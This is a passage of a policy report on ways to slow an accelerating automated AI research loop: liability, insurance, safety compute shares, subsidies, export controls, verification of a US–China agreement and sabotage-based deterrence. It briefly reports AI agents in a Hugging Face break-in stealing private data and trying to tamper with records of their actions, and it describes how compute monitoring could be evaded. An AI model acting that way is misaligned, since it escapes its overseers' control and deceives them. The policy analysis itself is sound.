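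The advantage of liability over a tax is that the government does not have to estimate the risk in advance. A company that knows its own systems can decide whether it is cheaper to add safeguards, slow down or accept the risk. This works well as long as the company can pay for any damage it causes. The table shows what happens when it can't, using made-up numbers for a company that could pay at most $200 billion.

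| Accident | Chance per year | Damage | Expected damage per year | What the company expects to pay per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Severe | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Extreme | 0.1% | $50 trillion | $50 billion | $200 million |

The company has a strong reason to prevent the moderate accident, but it expects to pay only 0.4% of the damage from the extreme one. A real AI company might pay even less, because much of its value lies in future profits, which a disaster could wipe out. It would pay nothing if everyone died, because nobody would be left to sue.

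Some proposals try to solve this with very high damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil proposes changing the law so that people can sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Suppose courts wanted the company above to take the full $50 billion a year of extreme risk into account. If it had a near miss every two years, they would have to add $100 billion to each award. If it had one only every ten years, they would have to add $500 billion, more than the company could pay.

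Robin Hanson's essay *Foom Liability* comes closest to a liability rule for the feedback loop ("foom" is slang for a sudden AI takeoff). He proposes the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages the company owes, H is the harm to victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, deception, theft and poor monitoring. If H and M are both $50 million and F is 2, the company owes $200 million when there is one warning sign and $25.6 billion when there are all eight.

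The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have shown at least three of the eight warning signs, because OpenAI's agents acted autonomously, stole private information and, as Chan and colleagues report, tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. With F at 2, damages would have been eight times as high as with no warning signs. But the formula penalizes dangerous accidents much more than fast research, because self-improvement is only one of the eight signs. A company could avoid the increase for self-improvement only by showing that self-improvement had not contributed to the harm.

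Speed would also weaken liability, because a major lawsuit can last longer than the 17 months in the example. Managers who are sure their AI is safe also won't expect to pay damages, whereas they would have to pay a tax whatever they believed.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make AI companies pay some of the cost of damage before it occurred. A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests that the most ambitious AI companies should insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Given the risks in the table above, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be about $1.2 billion a year. The reply argues that insurers would have better incentives than politicians to study the risks carefully.

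A rule like this would change the behaviour of small companies most. Without it, a company with only $1 billion in assets could risk a $100 billion accident and pay just 1% of the cost. A company that could already pay $200 billion would face little additional liability, though its insurer might demand better safeguards. Either company's insurance would cover at most 0.2% of a $50 trillion disaster.

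Insurers would also have very few past accidents to base their prices on. They might refuse to sell cover, and a rule requiring insurance would then amount to a ban. Hanson quotes Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, as saying that he could see the liability proposal helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Liability is worth having because it rewards safeguards against the most likely accidents, but it is a poor way to control the pace of progress. No bill appears to propose a special liability rule for automated AI research.

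### A fixed share of compute for safety

A government could require companies to spend a minimum share of their research compute on safety, as California's SB 27 would allow. If the company in the 17-month example had to move 20% of its AI researchers to safety work, nine doublings would take about 23 months instead of 17, and progress would still accelerate. If a company had to move 20% of its chips to safety work, and its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, it would have as many chips for capability research as before within about ten weeks.

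The main benefit is that safety research would grow along with capability research. Every time better software doubled the number of AI researchers a company could run, it would also double the number working on safety. A fixed safety budget would fall further behind each time. But safety research might still progress more slowly than capability research, because AI may be much worse at it.

Companies could count projects that improve both safety and capabilities toward the share of resources meant for safety. Reserving part of that share for outside safety researchers would help, because they have less reason to choose projects that improve the company's products.

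### Paying for safer work

In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes redirecting resources once automated research becomes dangerous. The government would set thresholds for risky kinds of research and encourage any company that crossed one to move compute and staff into applications, research on safer AI, or defences such as better cybersecurity. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

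IFP says that any policy adopted now should meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little or is useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
- It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator whose powers someone is likely to misuse.

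By these standards, a tax on all AI use is bad policy because it slows the spread of existing AI. A tax on only automated research that rose with the speed of progress could meet the first three criteria. It could also meet the fifth if the law set the rate by a fixed formula, so that officials could not favour particular companies.

IFP does not recommend such a tax, and it does not say what incentive would persuade a company to move most of its chips. It suggests that a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pay for compute for safety teams at frontier developers, and it wants the agency to have at least $84 million a year. If a company would move a chip from capability research to safety for an extra $1 an hour, spending the entire $84 million this way would move only about 9,600 chips for a year, or 1% of the stock of a developer with a million.

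Small sums can do much more in fields where few people work. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide are developing ways to verify how AI chips are used. Funders could multiply that number with grants and prizes, without matching a frontier developer's budget.

A prize goes to whoever first solves a problem. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, once one is developed that meets a given standard. Chan and colleagues suggest both for safety research and for neglected uses such as treatments for rare or poorly funded diseases. The government pays only for success, but it has to define success beforehand, which is feasible for a vaccine or a tool that finds software flaws and much harder for an AI system that reliably shares human goals.

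Any of these payments can fail to change what companies do. A developer that receives free compute for safety might cut its own safety budget by the same amount, so the government should pay only for work beyond what the company did before. Paying for applications can even strengthen the loop, because companies can spend the revenue from successful products on more chips for research.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines a similar policy for jobs, in which governments encourage inventions that raise demand for workers. It finds that this steering is more valuable where social safety nets work badly. As AI makes human labour less valuable, steering first becomes more useful, but beyond some point governments do better by redistributing income. The paper's model does not cover catastrophic risk. The case for steering AI away from such risk does not weaken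 in the same way, because governments could not compensate the victims of an irreversible disaster as they can compensate people who lose their jobs.

### Giving rivals access to internal models

Requiring companies to share their models could reduce the reward for winning the race. Under one proposal, a company that started using a new model internally would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies too. A model that was better at AI research would then help every company, so each would have less reason to build one. In the earlier example, a company that goes fast gains 4 points and loses 3 through the added risk. If 2 of the 4 points came from having better research tools than its rival, sharing the tools would reduce the gain to 2, less than the 3 it loses, and the company would prefer to go slowly.

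However, companies would still want better models to sell. Lagging rivals could also use the leader's model to catch up, which might speed up the whole industry. In Burtsev's simulation, described earlier, companies that shared their work reached superintelligence in less than half the time. Sharing would also give more people access to the most dangerous models, although outside researchers could test them sooner. A company could cheat by offering a weaker version or charging rivals a very high price.

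Nobody appears to have introduced a bill that requires this kind of sharing. Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would require companies to report on models they use internally. The FRONTIER Act would require regular confidential risk summaries, and the AI Incident Reporting Act specifically covers incidents involving models that can greatly speed up AI research. IFP also wants companies to voluntarily publish data on how much of their research is done by AI. Such data could ease the race if it showed that rivals were slower than feared, or intensify it if rivals were ahead.

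### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Effect on the loop's speed | Information needed | Cost to beneficial uses | Ease of evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant tax on research compute | Slows it once | Compute used for automated research | Low if other uses are exempt | Fairly easy, by relabelling research as product work |
| Rising tax on research compute | Could stop the acceleration | The same, plus frequent measurements of AI progress | Low at first, higher if the rate climbs | The same, with more to gain as the rate rises |
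| Tax on tokens, revenue or electricity | Very small at the proposed rates | Sales records or power bills | Falls on nearly all uses | Hard for sales and electricity, but a sales tax misses internal research |
| Strict liability and insurance | Small, mainly through added safeguards | Who caused the harm, and how likely accidents are | Moderate, because it may deter useful products | Hard after a visible accident, easy if nobody can trace the harm |
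| Minimum share of compute for safety | Slows it once | How companies divide their compute, and what counts as safety | Low | Easy, by counting projects with both purposes |
| Subsidies, prizes and purchase commitments | Small unless many chips leave AI research | What companies would have done anyway, and whether the work succeeded | None for users, but taxpayers pay | Fairly easy, by cutting the company's own spending |
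| Access to rivals' internal models | Uncertain, and possibly faster at first | Which models a company uses, and whether rivals get the same version | Low, but with a higher risk of theft or misuse | Fairly easy, through weaker versions or high prices |

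## Would restrictions hold across companies and countries?

A limit on only one company or country works until its rivals catch up. American developers are roughly eight months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves room for a modest slowdown but not for a long pause. Anything stricter would need an agreement between the United States and China in which each side could verify that the other was complying, and much of the technology for that is still experimental.

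### When a limit hands over the lead

The displacement objection is that a limit on one developer or country may pass the lead to a less careful one. This can happen only if an unrestricted rival is able to catch up, the limit lasts long enough for it to do so, and the rival takes fewer precautions than the developer it overtakes. If any of these conditions fails, the limit delays dangerous systems without passing the lead to a less careful developer.

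Within one country, a law that covers every frontier developer largely answers the objection. IFP thinks the US government could enforce such a law today through the ordinary threat of legal action. A US law would not bind developers abroad, where the closest rivals are Chinese.

In August 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about eight months behind the frontier. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of only four months. Both figures probably exclude models that companies use only internally, so the true gap may be larger. The table shows how many months an unrestricted rival would need to catch up if it kept improving at today's pace.

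| Pace of the restricted leader | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 24-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Half of today's pace | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Three-quarters of today's pace | 16 | 32 | 96 |
| Today's pace | Never | Never | Never |

How much of its lead the leader would give up under a limit also depends on how fast it would otherwise have moved. Suppose AI labour would have doubled the leader's pace, putting it 20 months ahead after a year without limits instead of eight. Under a law that held it to today's pace, the leader would forgo the extra 12 months but keep its original eight-month lead. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause than against a limit on acceleration. Even the milder limit could not last indefinitely, because the rival would reach the same level of AI about eight months later, and the rival's own feedback loop might then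 speed up.

The speed of that loop would depend on the rival's chips. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. In the growth model, a developer that can run ten times as many AI researchers as an equally advanced rival improves its software 4 times as fast when λ is 0.6 and 25 times as fast when λ is 1.40. The United States could therefore restrict automated research to a tenth of its chips and still match China, even if China used all of its chips for that research. In practice, American companies split the US chips among themselves, while China could concentrate its chips on one project.

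Followers can also copy the leader through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than building the same abilities from scratch. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from doing this would add about seven months to the US lead. The industry has an interest in a high figure, but if the estimate is roughly right, copying closes almost half of what would otherwise be a 15-month gap. Slowing the leader would then slow its followers too, because they would have to wait longer for stronger models to copy.

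The risk of theft strengthens the objection. According to IFP, AI companies currently cannot stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing model weights. If a law barred an American developer from using its best model for AI research, a foreign government that stole the weights could still use the model for that purpose. A limit on internal use therefore needs strong security from the start.

### Export controls on chips

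Governments can also slow rivals by denying them chips. IFP says the United States has an advantage of 50 to 100 times over China in producing AI computing power, largely because existing export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China. The advantage in access is only tenfold because Chinese companies can get chips in four other ways:

- They buy American chips that Washington has approved for sale, such as Nvidia's H200.
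- Smugglers supply restricted ones.
- Foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung may make chips for companies in third countries that are fronts for Chinese buyers.
- Chinese developers rent the most powerful American chips from cloud companies. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time of IFP's report, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

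Three bills in Congress would close some of these gaps. The MATCH Act would extend controls on an important type of chip-making machine to all of China, the AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on exporting the most advanced chips into law, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where chips are.

IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. If the United States also stopped distillation, the lead might exceed two years in the best case. That looks optimistic, because the current lead and the gain from stopping distillation total 15 months (eight plus seven), so the chip controls would have to add more than nine.

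Export controls do not necessarily slow AI research overall. IFP points out that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China is one that American organisations cannot use. An export ban may therefore just move research from China to the United States, unless the United States also limits its own developers.

### How would anyone check?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer may use more than 10% of its chips to run AI researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of checking such rules into four parts. Inspectors have to find every large data centre, account for all the computing done there, confirm that the declared work took place, and test whether it complied with the rule.

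Each country would declare its large data centres, and inspectors would look for undeclared ones by comparing the list with chip sales records, satellite images and intelligence reports. *Superintelligence Strategy* says satellites can easily detect undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because a state could hide data centres or spread the chips over many places. Chips could also estimate their location by timing signals from known landmarks, but only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

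**Accounting for chip time.** A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator declares 68 million, the missing 4 million could be idle time or about 5,500 chips running secretly all month. Power meters can show roughly how heavily the chips were used, but a 5% error could hide nearly that many chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as thousands of chips running for several months, so the margin of error at one large site could conceal a serious violation.

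Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating a random sample of it on computers they trust and comparing the results. They would have to allow for some differences, because the same model does not always produce exactly the same output twice. Devices attached to the cables between chips could also record the data that passes through, or the chips could keep their own logs.

The hardest part of enforcing a rule on automated research is telling research from ordinary use. IFP hopes that power readings and similar data can reveal what type of work a data centre is doing, and it suggests a prize for solving the problem. But AI systems doing research run on inference, just like a customer's programming assistant, so inspectors probably could not use a power meter to tell the two apart. They would need to see the instructions, the outputs and how the outputs were used, such as to start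 a training run. A cap on all inference that a company runs for itself would be easier to check, but it would also restrict safety research.

These checks could expose a developer's most valuable secrets. A chip feature called Confidential Computing is meant to prevent this. Both sides first read and approve a test program. The developer then encrypts its data so that only this program, running on particular hardware, can open it. The program returns a short answer such as "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to prove where the answer came from. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this method with Anthropic and OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. IFP also suggests an AI inspector that would examine the data, report only whether the developer had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory.

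| Step | Usable today | Still experimental |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find large data centres | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence | Reliable location checks built into chips |
| Account for the chips' time | Company records, staff interviews, whistleblowers | Sensors precise enough to reveal small gaps |
| Confirm the declared work | Staff interviews | Repeating samples, recording data between chips |
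| Tell research from ordinary use | Inspectors who read the logs | Automatic checks of instructions and outputs |
| Protect secrets | Small pilots | Methods that withstand a hostile state |

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (features in the chips, devices on the network, and sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence). If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation, all six together would have about a 95% chance, and the three that rely on people would have a 78% chance. Those three need the least preparation, but they are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblowing and interviews. A violator would also look for the weakest point, so perfect monitoring of known data centres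 would achieve little if a secret one had a good chance of staying hidden.

Software progress makes all of this harder. IFP says training may be getting at least ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in two years. In the 17-month example, where software becomes 512 times as good, the same run would need about 20. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see it as a way to watch the newest models while society prepares defences. A limit on automated research would help, because slower software progress would keep violations large enough to detect for longer.

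IFP wants the US government and industry to set up a consortium to develop the missing verification tools. The consortium would provide test hardware, coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about small computing clusters. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. The contest seems particularly useful, since a verification method deserves little trust until people have tried hard to defeat it. IFP warns that without better tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". It is much easier to verify that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work.

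### A verified agreement

The most detailed plan for a US–China agreement is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked compliance. About 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

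The plan is also meant to keep either side from gaining by cheating. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity its rival had built since signing, either because the data centres had remote kill switches or because they were in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Friedman's main objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but cannot give a state a reason to keep it. Technology, leaders and the balance of power will change over the years, and both sides would still have to trust the initial declarations, the equipment and the inspectors. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

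The kill switches partly address this, because a state that left would lose its newest data centres. But they would not affect older chips or the remaining 1% of compute. In the growth model, a secret project with a hundredth of the chips would improve the same software only about a sixteenth as fast when λ is 0.6, and far more slowly when λ is higher. It would struggle to overtake open projects that kept improving at a moderate pace, but it could eventually overtake projects that had stopped. This is another reason to prefer a speed limit to a long pause, at least if inspectors can enforce the limit.

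*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter terms: a coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the size of training runs and dangerous research. It acknowledges that this would end the United States' lead, risk leaking sensitive information, and hurt industry and financial markets. The restriction on research matters most for the feedback loop because software can keep improving even if training runs do not get larger.

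### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that states would honour a voluntary halt, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that might dominate the world or escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

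The threats would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly degrade a rival's training runs, then openly hack its data centres or power plants. If that failed, it might bomb them, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders or hackers could still damage it. To reduce the risk of war, the strategy recommends that states agree on the steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

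Deterrence does not require either side to keep a promise, which is its main advantage over a treaty. Its main danger is escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. The paper also finds it implausible that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently.

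Deterrence works especially poorly against a feedback loop in software, because rivals might not detect the loop. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not be sure how much progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside, perhaps within weeks, and a mistake could mean bombing a data centre that was serving ordinary customers. Destroying a data centre would also leave any software discoveries intact if the developer had copies elsewhere. Inspections would reduce the risk of a mistake, so deterrence needs much of the same verification as a treaty.

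### Spending a lead on caution

Under the third strategy, the United States would lengthen its lead and use the extra time for safety. IFP argues that a longer lead would make it easier to justify moving compute away from automated research. It would also give Washington more influence in negotiations.

Under Gan's assumptions from earlier, eight months devoted entirely to safety research would remove about 85% of the hazard from later models. If safety research were a tenth as productive, eight months would remove 17% and two years would remove 44%.

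A country that slows down gives up some of its lead. Export controls and better security are compatible with slowing down because they can lengthen a lead without faster research at home. IFP also recommends more electricity and data centres, which would strengthen the American feedback loop unless the law limited how developers used them. Once a country has invested in a bigger lead, its politicians and companies may be reluctant to give any of it up.

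A company's lead over its domestic rivals may also be much smaller than its lead over foreign ones. If Anthropic were eight months ahead of China but only two months ahead of OpenAI, it could not spend eight months on safety alone without the risk that OpenAI would overtake it. The strategy therefore still needs a domestic law or an agreement among American developers. China might also see the growing gap as a bid for dominance, even if the United States meant to use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that an American project to build superintelligence first would provoke sabotage.

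The strategies can support each other. Tighter chip controls could start soon and buy time to build verification tools, but they might make China less willing to negotiate. A verified agreement is the only one of the three designed to slow both countries' feedback loops without an attack, but it is also the furthest from being ready.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to call for international oversight, but none of their main statements limits the pace of automated research. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), published a day later,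 gives the number of countries as 21.

The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they deploy models, but this might miss models that developers use only internally. The call also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Such a body could later administer an international agreement.

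The American government has favoured self-regulation. At the end of September, technology executives signed what Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as a "morally binding" accord. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the industry remains divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose slowing down.

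Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call of 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and promised to comply with safety standards throughout a model's life. That wording could cover internal use. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither Google nor Meta signed it.

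Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Although a year is fast for the UN, it is slow compared with an accelerating feedback loop. The UN's own forum on AI governance first met in July 2026 and will not meet again until May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

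A binding limit would depend mainly on the United States and China. Researchers from the two countries have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese university centre that runs them with Brookings. The Trump administration planned an official dialogue on AI risks for September 2026, and IFP urged both sides to use it to draft common guidelines for automated research and discuss verification methods. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country could improve safety at home without waiting for a treaty. That could start sooner, but without verification neither country would know whether the other was also holding back.
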